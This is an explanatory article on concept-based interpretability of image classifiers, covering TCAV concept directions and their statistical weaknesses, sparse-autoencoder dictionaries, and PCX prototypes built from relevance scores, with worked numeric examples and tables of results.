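# Explaining vision models with prototypes, text descriptions and concept directions

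## Activations, concepts and three ways to show them

A vision model is a neural network that computes something from an image, such as the class label "zebra". It has many layers between the pixels and the label, and each layer represents the image as a long list of numbers. In an ordinary classifier, training determines what these numbers represent, and they come without names. Concept-based explanation is the branch of interpretability research that tries to add names afterwards. Researchers match a pattern in the numbers with a familiar idea, such as "stripes", "beak" or "floppy ear", and then measure how that pattern affects the model's output.

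They present the pattern as a direction in the space of the numbers, a set of example patches, or a sentence. These three forms are not interchangeable, for reasons that depend on what the numbers are.

### What a layer puts out

GoogLeNet, also known as InceptionV1, sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, and interpretability researchers have studied it closely for years. Each layer applies the same set of detectors, or channels, at every position in the image. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) therefore describes a layer's output as a three-dimensional block of cells, with two axes for position and one for the channel. Each cell holds the activation of one neuron, a number that measures how strongly one detector responded at one position.

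The bird classifiers in *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) have convolutional layers that turn a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels into a grid of 7 by 7 positions, with up to 512 channels. With 512 channels, this block of numbers can be read as 49 vectors of 512 numbers, each belonging roughly to one patch of the photograph. To get a single vector for the whole image, *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) flattens the block into one list, which here would have 25,088 entries. *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) instead averages each channel over all positions, which leaves 512 entries. Stripes at the top and bottom of the picture change different entries in the flattened list but the same entries after averaging, so averaging loses their location. *CRAFT* recovers some of this information by cutting the image into crops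 beforehand, so that each averaged vector belongs to a small region.

Vision transformers, a newer family of networks, cut the image into patches and carry one vector per patch through the layers. They add one more vector, the class token, which gathers information about the whole image, as *Laying the Foundations for Vision and Multimodal Mechanistic Interpretability & Open Problems* explains. The layers mix information between positions, so a patch vector is a less reliable guide to the patch it started from. Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision*, point out that nearly all methods for finding concepts in parts of an image assume that an activation at a given position reflects the image at that position, and that transformers do not satisfy this assumption.

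Each vector is a point in **activation space**, which has as many dimensions as the vector has entries. For whole-image vectors from ResNet50 and Inception-v1, that is hundreds of thousands, according to *Best of both worlds* (2021). We can't view such a space directly, but *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019) presents a map, called an *activation atlas*, for InceptionV1. The method takes the vector at one random position in each of a million images and lays these vectors out in two dimensions. The resulting map has regions for animal ears, plants, buildings and watery backgrounds. Reducing the space to two dimensions distorts distances, so the atlas shows which vectors are close together more reliably than how far apart the groups are.

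A **unit** is anything in the network that gives one number per input. It can be a single neuron, a channel whose grid of responses has been reduced to an average or a maximum, or the score of an activation vector along some direction. The literature uses these terms loosely. For example, Lee, Lanza and Wermter (2023), in *From Neural Activations to Concepts*, use "neuron" for units and filters too. A unit doesn't have to be a part that the network's designers built. Kim, Kim and colleagues, in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, studied about 6,600 features of vision transformers extracted with sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary.

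To find out what a unit responds to, researchers run a collection of **probe images** through the model and rank them by the unit's activation. The highest-ranked images are called the **top-activating images**. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) did this for a family of curve detectors in an early layer of InceptionV1. The images with the strongest activations reliably contained curves in the expected orientation, while those in the middle of the range had rougher curves or curves at the wrong angle. Researchers who look only at the top-activating images miss that gradation. The results also depend on the collection, because a unit that responds to barcodes will appear to respond to something else if none of the probe images contain barcodes.

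### Why a heatmap stops short of the concept

The best-known way to explain an image classifier is a heatmap, or saliency map, which doesn't use concepts. It scores each pixel or region by how much it contributed to the chosen class and colours the image accordingly. This shows where the evidence is but not what it is, because, as *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* explains, a heatmap keeps the positions in the block of activations but adds up the channels. Suppose that at one spot on a zebra's flank, a stripe detector adds 3 to the "zebra" score and a fur detector adds 1. The map records 4 there, and it would record the same 4 if fur had added 3 and stripes 1.

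Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, present a heatmap for a photograph of a Northern Flicker, a woodpecker. It highlights the head, especially the black eye and a red stripe, but doesn't show whether the colour or the shape of these parts mattered. They also found that heatmaps for birds almost always highlight the head or upper body, so those for different species look much alike.

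Concepts can help explain a model's mistakes when a heatmap does not. Fel and colleagues examined a picture of an astronaut on the Moon that a ResNet50 had labelled "shovel". An ordinary heatmap did not explain the error, but their concept method traced the label to two patterns, which they interpreted as "dirt" and "ski pants", both common in photographs of people shovelling. *Visual-TCAV* (2024) describes a network that labelled an ox "dalmatian", with the concept "spotted" contributing more than half of the raw score for that class.

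The methods' inventors chose these as showcase examples. The name "ski pants" is a person's reading of some image crops, and Achtibat and colleagues say their names for the woodpecker's concepts rest on their subjective understanding of example images. A concept method narrows down what the network responded to, but naming that pattern still takes interpretation.

*Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting* (2025) notes a separate weakness of heatmaps. In tests that Adebayo and colleagues published in 2018, some methods produced similar maps for a trained network and a randomly initialized one. But even a perfectly faithful heatmap would add up the channels.

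### Stripes as a direction, as patches and as a sentence

For the concept "stripes", Kim and colleagues collected pictures of striped things and random pictures. From the two sets of activations they computed a **concept direction**, a vector in activation space that points from "not striped" towards "striped". A direction computed from example images in this way is called a concept activation vector (CAV). If *v* is the direction and *a* is the activation vector of a new image, the dot product *v · a*, which multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, measures how far the image lies along the direction. Researchers can also test the model by moving the activations of zebra pictures a little along *v* and checking whether the "zebra" score rises. Kim and colleagues found that stripes did matter for zebras, and *FastCAV* (2025) found the same with two different ways of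 computing the direction.

The same concept can appear as a set of patches, such as a zebra's flank, an awning and a pyjama sleeve. Fel and colleagues show each of their directions using the crops that score highest on it. For the class "chain saw", the crops appeared to show the engine, the blade, a human head, vegetation, jeans and a tree trunk. Looking at the patches requires no mathematics, but the viewer has to guess what they have in common, and the guess depends on which patches are selected. If every patch in the stripes set came from a zebra, "black and white" or "short fur" would fit just as well.

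A concept can also be described in words, such as "black and white stripes on an animal's coat". A description is quick to read, easy to search for among thousands of others, and can be specific enough to rule out a striped awning. But it loses detail. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* calls reducing a neuron to words a lossy operation and gives the example of GoogLeNet's several floppy-ear detectors, which appear to differ in how droopy and long the ears are and in what surrounds them. The label "floppy ear" fits them all, so it doesn't capture these differences. Some patterns are easy to recognize but have no good name, such as the column of shimmering light where the sun strikes rippling water.

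Many methods that connect words with images rely on **CLIP**, a model that places images and texts in one shared space. A photograph of a zebra and the words "a photo of a zebra" should be close together in this space, so a program can measure how well a phrase fits a picture without asking a person. CLIP is separate from the classifier under study, however. A high CLIP score between "stripes" and a unit's top-activating images indicates that the word fits those images, but it doesn't establish that the unit responds to the stripes rather than to something else the images share.

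### Which inputs count, and how a person is to know

Every concept explanation has to settle which inputs count as instances of the concept (membership) and how a person learns what the concept is (presentation). Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues draw a similar line when they divide a concept representation into a human-readable part, usually examples or text, and a latent part, the function that ties the concept to activations. The method of Kim and colleagues uses labelled pictures as the human-readable part and a linear classifier of activation vectors as the latent part.

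A direction nearly determines which images belong to a concept. A direction for stripes, for example, assigns a number to any image and so ranks images from least to most striped, but deciding whether an image counts as striped also requires a cut-off, which the vector does not contain. People can't tell what the concept is by looking at the direction, which is a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers, and the label its maker gives it may mislead them. Kim and colleagues computed a direction from pictures of CEOs and used it to sort pictures of stripes. The top three were pinstripes, which they suggest may relate to a CEO's suits and ties. Someone who knew the direction only by the name "CEO" would be unlikely to expect it to rank fabrics.

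With a sentence it is the other way round. Anybody can read "black and white stripes". Whether a barcode qualifies, or a badger, is up to the reader, and the reader's verdict may not match the unit's activation. (In CLIP itself the contrast softens, because there the sentence has a vector of its own and can rank images by similarity.)

A **prototype** is a representative point in the model's internal space, and people see it through the training images or patches nearest to it. Once somebody has chosen a measure of distance and a radius, inputs within that radius can count as instances of the concept. The images can leave it unclear which property the prototype represents. For example, a patch of zebra has a colour, a texture and an outline.

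All this assumes that a unit has one concept to explain, but a **polysemantic** unit responds to several unrelated things. The standard example is neuron 4e:55 of InceptionV1, which Olah and colleagues found responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. The images they generated to excite the neuron contained whiskers, furry legs and shiny bonnets, rather than some subtle property that cats and cars share. A correct description of this neuron therefore has to list more than one concept. Researchers disagree about how typical such neurons are. The essay *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites 2013 work by Szegedy and colleagues, who found single neurons in vision models no more interpretable than random combinations of neurons. Olah and colleagues, who estimate that they have spent thousands of hours studying individual neurons, believe that the typical neuron is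 understandable, and that when a neuron is not, some other direction may be.

### Several things called a prototype

The word "prototype" can be confusing because it has more than one meaning. One is the centre of a cluster of activations. ACE, a method by Ghorbani and colleagues, cuts the images of a class into segments, runs each segment through the network and groups the resulting vectors. Fel and colleagues describe the results as prototypes, while Ghorbani and colleagues called them "concepts". The centre of a cluster is an average and may not match any real segment exactly, so people look at the segments nearest to it instead.

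In other work, a prototype is a typical prediction. Researchers group predictions by relevance, a score for how much each unit contributed to a particular output, rather than by how active each unit was. The class "zebra" might then have one prototype for predictions that rely mainly on stripes and another for those that rely on savannah grass. Two images could activate the stripe detectors equally and still belong to different groups if those detectors contributed more to one prediction than to the other.

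In Chen and colleagues' network, each prototype is a **prototypical part**, a patch from a training image that the network uses to classify new images. During training, they replace each prototype vector with the nearest patch vector from a training image of the same class, so the picture shown to the user corresponds exactly to the vector the network uses. The network then uses similarity to that vector to calculate the class. In an earlier design by Li and colleagues, prototypes stood for entire images, and a separate decoder had to draw them. Chen and colleagues report that this decoder failed to produce realistic pictures for natural photographs.

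In an older sense, a prototype is a training example that someone selects to summarise a dataset, which need not involve the inside of a network. *Natural Example-Based Explainability* (2023), a survey, includes this sense. A picture captioned "prototype" may therefore show part of the model's computation or a summary that an analyst made afterwards.

### The survey taxonomy

*Concept-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Poeta, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2025) reviews papers from 2017 to July 2023 and sorts their concepts into four types, using a bird classifier as its running example.

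| Type | Definition | Example | Where researchers use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic concept | An attribute or abstraction that people define | A beak | Finished models, and models built around concepts |
| Unsupervised concept basis | A cluster of similar samples that the network learns | Green birds | Finished models, and models built around concepts |
| Prototype | A training sample or part of one | A hooked beak | Only models built around concepts |
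| Textual concept | A piece of a text that describes a class | "A bird with bright feathers" | Only models built around concepts, as of the review |

The taxonomy by Poeta and colleagues groups concepts by where they come from, so its categories do not match the division into directions, patches and sentences. Its definition of "prototype" is narrower than in much of the literature, because it requires the network's weights to encode the prototype. ACE's cluster centres count as unsupervised bases. Textual concepts are also defined narrowly, as concepts that come from descriptions of the classes and that the model uses as it classifies. This excludes sentences about neurons in a trained network, though methods for writing them already existed, such as MILAN, which Lee and colleagues cover in their 2023 survey. The closest category for these sentences is "node-concept association", which is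 on a separate axis for types of explanation.

Concept directions fall under more than one heading. The stripes direction of Kim and colleagues is symbolic, since people chose the concept and supplied the pictures. Network Dissection is also symbolic, though it computes no direction and instead matches single filters with regions that people have labelled. The directions of Fel and colleagues count as unsupervised bases because an algorithm found them without labels, even though Fel and colleagues also call them concept activation vectors.

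## Finding a concept direction and what it leaves open

Kim and colleagues computed their stripes direction using Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), a procedure that many later methods build on. The calculation is short, but the result depends on easily overlooked choices, such as which other pictures the user compares the striped ones with.

### From two sets of pictures to a vector

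The striped pictures and the random ones can come from outside the model's training data, and the concept doesn't have to be one of the model's classes. A small set of pictures is sometimes enough. Using 30 pictures per concept from an image search engine, Kim and colleagues found that "arms" mattered more to the class "dumbbell" than the other concepts they tried.

The user runs both sets through the model up to a chosen layer, records each image's activation vector *a*, and trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets. Training fits a vector *v* and a number *b* to make *v · a + b* positive for the striped images and negative for the random ones. The points where this expression equals zero form a flat boundary, and *v* is perpendicular to it, pointing towards the striped side. The CAV is *v* scaled to length 1.

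Suppose a layer outputs only two numbers, and the trained classifier has *v* = (0.8, 0.6) and *b* = −2. An image with the activation vector (3, 1) scores 0.8 × 3 + 0.6 × 1 − 2 = 1, so it falls on the striped side, while one with the vector (1, 1) scores −0.6 and falls on the other side.

### Measuring the effect on a class

A high score doesn't show that the model uses stripes to recognize zebras. To test this, Kim and colleagues calculate a directional derivative, the rate at which the raw "zebra" score rises as the activations move a tiny distance along *v*:

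*S(x) = ∇h(a) · v*

Here *a* is the activation vector of image *x*, and *h* is the part of the network that turns activations into the raw "zebra" score. The gradient *∇h(a)* lists how strongly that score responds to each activation. The **TCAV score** is the share of zebra images for which *S* is positive. With five zebra photographs and the *v* from above, the calculation might look like this:

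| Photograph | Gradient | *S* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, −1) | 1.6 − 0.6 = 1.0 |
| 2 | (1, 1) | 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4 |
| 3 | (−1, 0.5) | −0.8 + 0.3 = −0.5 |
| 4 | (0.5, 0) | 0.4 + 0 = 0.4 |
| 5 | (3, −3) | 2.4 − 1.8 = 0.6 |

Four of the five values are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.8. The score depends only on the signs of the values, so it would still be 0.8 if all four positive values were 0.001. It doesn't mean that stripes supply 80% of the evidence for "zebra".

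Kim and colleagues tested TCAV on networks for which they had a good idea of the right answer. They trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written into the images, and varied how often the captions were wrong. A network that still did well on pictures without captions must have relied on the picture. TCAV scores closely followed accuracy on pictures without captions. When 50 people judged from saliency maps whether the picture or the caption mattered more, they were right 52% of the time, against 50% for guessing. This was a fairly easy case for TCAV, since a caption and a cab have little in common.

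TCAV helped explain why a model that graded diabetic eye disease often rated mild cases as moderate. It showed that the model's "mild" grade was sensitive to a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with a higher grade. The doctor who reviewed the result said she would like to tell the model to give that sign less weight.

The user can also add the direction to an image's activations, or subtract it, and run the remaining layers on the result. Pfau, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Semantic Interpretability*, use a step like this instead of the derivative. They trained a model on images of lymph node tissue in which they had raised the contrast of the cancerous samples, then changed the contrast of test images by 3% and measured how much each prediction moved. Their predicted effects had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the measured ones, while TCAV's derivatives had a correlation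 of −0.09, no better than chance. Kim and colleagues designed the TCAV score for whole classes, so this result doesn't refute it, but it is a reason not to read much into the derivative for a single image.

### Separating the effect from chance

Any two sets of images yield a vector, even if both are random. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the training, typically 500 times, with a new batch of random images each time. They then use a t-test to check whether the TCAV scores differ reliably from 0.5, the value expected from a meaningless direction. This removed a spurious result in one layer, where dots had seemed important for zebras.

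Pfau and colleagues found the t-test far too lenient. When they tried it on pairs that seemed unrelated, colours with the class "apron" and textures with "great white shark", every pair came out significant. Their alternative shuffles the labels "concept" and "not concept" among the images, computes a direction from each shuffled set, and counts how often these noise directions score at least as far from neutral as the real one. After a correction for multiple tests, none of the unrelated pairs passed. The pairs were judged unrelated only by intuition, so some of the t-test's positives may have been real, but a test that passes every control can't filter out much.

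Even for a relevant concept, the TCAV score can change depending on which random images are drawn. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, warn that a user may get 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next. They prove, under mild assumptions, that the variance of a CAV shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/*N*, where *N* is the number of random images. The variance of the TCAV score may not shrink this way, because derivatives close to zero can keep switching sign. If photograph 4 in the table had a value of 0.001, a slight turn of *v* could lower the score from 0.8 to 0.6. Averaging the score over several independent runs reduces this variance.

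*FastCAV* makes the direction steadier by finding it without an iteratively trained classifier. It subtracts the mean activation of all the images from the mean activation of the concept images. Subtracting the mean of the random images instead would give the same direction. The paper measures stability by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. Across 30 sets of random images, directions in ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, had an average similarity of 0.82 with FastCAV and 0.40 with the usual classifier. FastCAV took about 1 second per direction instead of 135, and separated concept images from random ones about equally well. The added stability is unsurprising, since the concept images stay the same from run to run and only the overall mean changes. But for the same reason, if most of the striped pictures show grass,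 every run will include grass in the direction.

### What else gets into the direction

A CAV always contrasts a concept with a negative set, which the user may not have chosen carefully. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from a classifier for melanoma, a skin cancer. With random skin images as the negative set, classifiers for medical concepts such as "irregular streaks" were only 50–65% accurate. Using images that experts had labelled as lacking the feature raised accuracy to 60–75%, but the directions then looked wrong. The closest match for "regular vascular structures" was "irregular vascular structures", probably because the two shared a negative set. Nicolson and colleagues concluded that neither version gave meaningful TCAV scores for the medical concepts.

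Kim and colleagues make the contrast explicit with what they call a relative CAV. The user trains the classifier on two chosen concepts, such as brown hair and black hair, and the result measures which of the two an image is closer to. This measure is narrower, but the user knows which concepts it compares.

The measured influence of a concept can also depend on the choice of layer. Nicolson and colleagues built a dataset of simple shapes, called Elements, in which they controlled what each class depended on. For the class "solid red squares", the concept "cross" had a positive influence in one layer and a negative influence in the next, although classifiers recognized shapes with more than 93% accuracy in every layer. In a ResNet50, stripes seemed to have a positive influence on "tiger" and "leopard" in a late layer but no effect in earlier ones. Such conflicts are a minority. The direction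 of the effect was evenly split across layers for 5.5% of the combinations of concept and class in Elements, and for 2.1% of those in the ResNet50.

Nicolson and colleagues recommend computing the direction in several layers, which can reveal a conflict between layers but doesn't resolve it. In the melanoma model, a ruler in the picture seemed to raise the cancer score in one layer and lower it in another. The classifiers for the two layers differed in accuracy by less than one percentage point, so there was no obvious reason to trust either layer more.

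Concepts that occur together tend to produce similar directions, a problem known as **entanglement**. In one version of Elements, every red shape was a triangle, although triangles also came in other colours. The direction for red overlapped with the one for triangles, so the triangle's effect was attributed to red, and a model trained on this version appeared to use red to recognize striped triangles. Nicolson and colleagues think it unlikely that colour played a part, because the model correctly classified all 2,374 test images that contained a striped triangle. They also found that directions for colours pointed away from one another, so the "red" direction partly stands for "not blue" and "not green".

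A user can check for entanglement by comparing the directions of related concepts. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) does this on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity portraits, and finds that the directions for "smiling", "high cheekbones" and "mouth slightly open" are very similar. To separate them, the paper trains the directions with an added penalty for overlap. If the penalty is too strong, the directions are at right angles but no longer follow their concepts. Even with a moderate penalty, someone must judge how much the concepts overlap in meaning, because people who smile usually do open their mouths and raise their cheeks.

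Position matters too when the user flattens a layer's grid of activations into one list, because *v* then has separate weights for each position in the image. Nicolson and colleagues fold *v* back into the grid and calculate the length of the vector at each position to map where the direction has most weight. If the example pictures have stripes only on the left, the weight is concentrated on the left of the map. Directions that depend on position can be useful. For a class defined as "striped triangles on the left", the direction for stripes on the left had a high TCAV score, while the one for stripes on the right often scored no differently from random directions, which showed that the model took position into account.

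It can also show that a direction is lopsided. In the melanoma model, the direction for dark picture borders had most of its weight along the top edge. Randomly flipping the example images made the classifier more accurate but barely changed the map.

### Roads or shiny metal

Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) show in *Probing the Probes* that a classifier's accuracy on new images is not a good check on whether its direction represents the concept. They trained classifiers on activations from a ResNet50 for 148 kinds of object, using 50 images with the object and 50 without for each. The activation space has so many dimensions that each classifier separated its training images perfectly. Many different boundaries could have done so, and nothing in the training ensures that the learned boundary depends on the object itself.

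For each object, they then collected images that the classifier had wrongly identified as containing it, and trained a second classifier to detect whatever those images shared. This second classifier was trained without any images of the object, yet it detected the object with 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for the original. The two classifiers' directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, higher than the 0.44 between "sink" and "toilet". Much of what the original direction captured was therefore the object's usual surroundings.

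Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues compared two ways of finding the direction for the concept "car". The ordinary classifier learns only whether a picture contains a car. A **segmentation-based CAV** also uses the car's outline. At each grid position, it multiplies the activations by the matching entries of *v* and adds the results. Training adjusts *v* until these sums are high inside the outline and low outside it.

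They then looked at the test pictures of cars whose activations were most similar to each direction. For the classifier-based direction, these tended to be wide scenes with roads, vegetation and buildings. For the segmentation-based direction, they showed shiny metal parts, and the cars took up much more of the frame. Every candidate picture contained a car, so a user who saw only one of these sets would probably have accepted the label. Neither set establishes what its direction represents, since shiny metal is no more equivalent to a car than a street scene is.

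To measure the problem across all the objects, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues replaced the backgrounds of the test images with random scenes. They also calculated how much of the positive evidence for each object came from inside its outline. "Pooled" directions use the same weights at every position.

| How they found the direction | Accuracy, ordinary images | Accuracy, new backgrounds | Evidence inside the object |
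|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 82.9% | 55.1% | 16.1% |
| Classifier, pooled | 84.8% | 57.1% | 18.6% |
| Difference of means | 80.4% | 53.5% | 14.3% |
| Segmentation | 63.3% | 59.0% | 23.1% |
| Segmentation, pooled | 72.8% | 60.7% | 22.5% |

Guessing would give 50%, so even the best direction did poorly once the background was no longer a clue. Some of the drop may come from the pasted images, which look unlike anything in the model's training data. The difference of means did worst on new backgrounds, and FastCAV computes the same direction, so it has the same weakness despite its stability. Extra training images don't help this method much. If 99 of 100 horse pictures show a pasture, the average will contain pasture whatever the last picture shows, whereas a classifier can adjust its boundary to fit the exception.

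The directions still carry information about their concepts. For every method, moving the activations along the "dog" direction raised the scores of dog breeds about 70% of the time, compared with close to 50% for most other classes. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues recommend pooling, outlines where they are available, and more example images, especially of objects in unusual surroundings. When they removed the part of the "car" direction that overlapped with a direction trained on wrongly accepted images, roads and vegetation became much less prominent in pictures generated to match the "car" direction. They also suggest mapping which parts of an image contribute to the score. For "building", these maps often highlighted an upper corner, perhaps because the model uses sky there as a clue, which the nearest images had not made apparent.

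### Directions without labels

A CAV can only test an idea that the user already has. To look for others, researchers collect activations from many images and search for a set of directions from which they can rebuild all of them. This set is a **dictionary**, and each activation vector *a* becomes a weighted sum of its directions:

*a ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₖdₖ*

The directions *d* are the same for every image, while the weights *z* vary. An algorithm chooses both to minimise the squared difference between the original and rebuilt vectors. *Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) shows that several well-known methods solve this problem and differ mainly in the restrictions they add. ACE, which groups image segments into clusters, allows only one direction per vector, with a weight of 1. *CRAFT* uses non-negative matrix factorisation, in which neither the weights nor the entries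 of the directions can be negative, so parts can add up but never cancel out.

Sparse autoencoders allow a large dictionary but only a few non-zero weights at a time. Suppose that the dictionary contains (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The vector (3, 4) is 3 times the first plus 4 times the second, but it is also 5 times the third. An SAE should prefer the second solution, because it uses one direction instead of two. A small network calculates the weights, and a weighted sum then rebuilds the vector. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) writes the two steps as:

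*z = σ(Wᵀ(a − b₀) + b)*

*â = Dz + b₀*

The columns of *D* are the dictionary's directions, and *W*, *b* and *b₀* are other numbers that training adjusts to bring *â* close to *a*. The function *σ* sets many of the weights to zero. One common design keeps only the *K* largest weights, while another adds a penalty on their total size during training. Like other neural networks, SAEs learn from small batches of data, so they are practical for very large collections of activations. On four large vision models, Fel and colleagues found that SAEs rebuilt activations more accurately than older methods that used the same number of non-zero weights.

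*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) explains that all of this assumes a few concepts combine to produce each activation. A small reconstruction error doesn't prove that they do, and different dictionaries can rebuild the same data about equally well. When Fel and colleagues retrained an SAE with only the random seed changed, the best-matching pairs of directions had an average cosine similarity of about 0.5. They suggest that, as a first approximation, half of the concepts survive and half are new, although the average would also be about 0.5 if every direction had turned by 60 degrees. For the class "rabbit", the second most important concept in one run had no good match in another.

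The Archetypal SAE requires each direction to be a weighted average of real activation vectors, which stops the directions from drifting into parts of the space that contain no data. This made the dictionaries about as stable as those of the older methods, and a version that allows small departures from the rule reconstructed activations as accurately as ordinary SAEs.

Users can do almost everything with a direction from any of these dictionaries that they can do with a CAV. The weight *z* scores new images, a directional derivative measures the direction's effect on a class, and adding or subtracting the direction changes the model's output. But unlike a CAV, the direction doesn't come with a set of pictures that somebody chose to represent an idea. A user may learn that direction 2,317 strongly raises the "rabbit" score without knowing whether it stands for ears, fur or grass, so somebody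 still has to attach examples or words to it.

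## Extracting prototypes from a trained classifier

Each direction in the previous section stands for one concept, but a prediction usually depends on several. A classifier might recognize a flamingo by its feathers, its red colour and the water around its legs. *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary* (Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues, 2023) introduces Prototypical Concept-based Explanations (PCX), a method for finding the combinations of concepts a classifier typically relies on. In PCX, a prototype is a typical prediction, not a typical image or patch. The method works on a trained classifier without retraining it, and the user can compare any new prediction with the prototypes to see what is unusual about it.

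### From relevance scores to a prototype

The user chooses a layer and runs the training images of one class through the model. For each image, PCX calculates the relevance of every unit in the layer to the score for that class. Dreyer and colleagues mostly use layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts with the class score and works backwards. At each layer, it divides a unit's relevance among the units that fed into it:

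*Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) Rⱼ*

Here *zᵢⱼ* is what unit *i* contributed to the input of unit *j*, and *zⱼ* is the total input of unit *j*. If a unit has a relevance of 6 and received 2 from a stripe detector and 1 from a fur detector, the stripe detector gets 4 of that relevance and the fur detector gets 2. Most of the experiments use LRP-ε, which adds a small number to the denominator so that the result doesn't become very large when *zⱼ* is close to zero.

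PCX then adds up each channel's relevance over all positions and rescales the results so that their absolute values sum to 1. This gives a vector *ν* for each prediction, with one entry per channel.

The vectors for a class tend to form clusters, and PCX describes them with a **Gaussian mixture**, a sum of several bell-shaped clouds:

*p(ν) = λ₁N(ν; μ₁, Σ₁) + … + λₖN(ν; μₖ, Σₖ)*

Each cloud has a centre *μ*, a weight *λ* for its share of the predictions, and a covariance matrix *Σ*, which describes how much the relevances vary and which ones rise and fall together. The centres are the prototypes, and PCX illustrates each one with the training images whose vectors are closest to it.

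With eight prototypes per class, the clouds often correspond to differences that people can recognize. An EfficientNet's prototypes for "hen" separated brown, white and black hens, while those of a VGG-16 for "ice bear" separated bears on ice, in water and against a grey background. (EfficientNet and VGG-16 are both widely used image classifiers.)

### Comparing a new flamingo with the usual ones

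For a new image, PCX calculates *ν* in the same way and then the log-likelihood, *log p(ν)*. A low value means that the model reached its prediction in an unusual way for that class. To find out what was unusual, the user subtracts the nearest prototype:

*Δ = ν − μ*

The numbers below are invented, for a layer with only three units:

| Unit | Prototype | New image | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
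| Feather | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Red | 0.4 | 0.1 | −0.3 |
| Water | 0.1 | 0.4 | +0.3 |

The model relied on feathers as much as usual, but less on red and more on water. Dreyer and colleagues show a real flamingo with the same pattern. The image's likelihood was slightly below the ordinary range, and its closest match was a prototype of flamingos standing in water. A heatmap or a list of relevant concepts would have shown that water mattered for this image, but not that it mattered more than usual.

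How unusual the image is depends on the covariances as well as the difference, because the likelihood depends on the squared distance *ΔᵀΣ⁻¹Δ*. In the example, the three relevances always add up to 1, so red and water are enough to describe an image. Suppose each has a standard deviation of 0.2. The squared distance is 3 if flamingos with less red usually have more water, with a correlation of −0.5. It rises to 9 if red and water usually increase together, with a correlation of +0.5, which makes the same picture much more unusual.

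Users can compare two classes in the same way. In a VGG-16, the prototypes for two birds, the brambling and the robin, had a cosine similarity of 0.8. Orange-brown colouring mattered for both, but a grey-and-white spotted texture mattered more for the brambling.

### Relevance or activation

PCX could also group predictions by how active each unit was. To compare the two groupings, Dreyer and colleagues used animal classes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, because the correct groups were already known. They computed eight prototypes from eight classes of the same family, such as cats or terriers, and measured how often they matched new predictions with the right prototype. They call this coverage, and guessing would give 12.5%. They also tested whether the likelihood could separate these eight classes from five others in the same family, with 50 as the chance level.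 Stability is the similarity between prototypes fitted to different subsets of the images, with a maximum of 100.

| Measure | Based on | VGG-16 | ResNet-18 | EfficientNet-B0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | LRP-ε relevance | 56.4 | 66.5 | 71.3 |
| Coverage | Mean activation | 24.8 | 41.6 | 36.1 |
| Outlier detection | LRP-ε relevance | 70.9 | 78.8 | 82.8 |
| Outlier detection | Mean activation | 55.8 | 60.8 | 60.2 |
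| Stability | LRP-ε relevance | 91.7 | 90.6 | 96.1 |
| Stability | Mean activation | 98.7 | 98.8 | 92.8 |

These are averages over many layers, and later layers generally did better. Relevance has a clear advantage in coverage and outlier detection, but the test probably favours it. Relevance is calculated from the score of a particular class, so its vectors contain some information about which class was chosen, while activations don't. This information doesn't help a user find different kinds of flamingo, because every vector is calculated from the same "flamingo" score.

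In another test, which depends less on telling classes apart, Dreyer and colleagues switched off units in order of their importance to the nearest prototype and measured how quickly the class score fell. Relevance again did better by a small margin, scoring 12.2 against 11.1 for VGG-16 and 7.4 against 5.9 for EfficientNet. Relevance vectors are also more concentrated on a few units, so a person has less to inspect.

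The formula for relevance also matters. A variant of LRP that is less sensitive to noise had a stability of 98 to 99 in all three networks, but its coverage was only 42.3, 56.5 and 50.2. Multiplying each activation by its gradient is simpler and gave almost the same results as LRP-ε for VGG-16 and ResNet-18, but coverage was about 20 points lower for EfficientNet.

### How many prototypes, and what shape

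The user has to choose the number of prototypes. With one prototype for "fireboat", the nearest images showed boats spraying water. With four, some prototypes showed boats that weren't spraying. One prototype for "space shuttle" mixed several scenes, while four separated launches, landings and exhibition halls.

Using more prototypes improves coverage and outlier detection, but makes the prototypes less stable and gives the user more to look at. Dreyer and colleagues found no clear gain from more prototypes in the switching-off test, except when they removed only the most relevant 10% of units. They leave open how to choose the number automatically. A sensible approach is to start with one prototype and add more until the new ones look like minor variations. This depends on the user's judgement, and a small but important group may not appear until late.

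K-means is a simpler way to find the centres. It assigns each vector to the nearest centre and ignores the shape of the clouds. Dreyer and colleagues use it as the starting point for the mixture. K-means alone had a coverage of 55.7, 62.8 and 66.9 for the three networks, compared with 56.4, 66.5 and 71.3 for the full mixture. The difference is negligible for VGG-16 but larger for EfficientNet, where most of the gain came from the covariances rather than from better centres.

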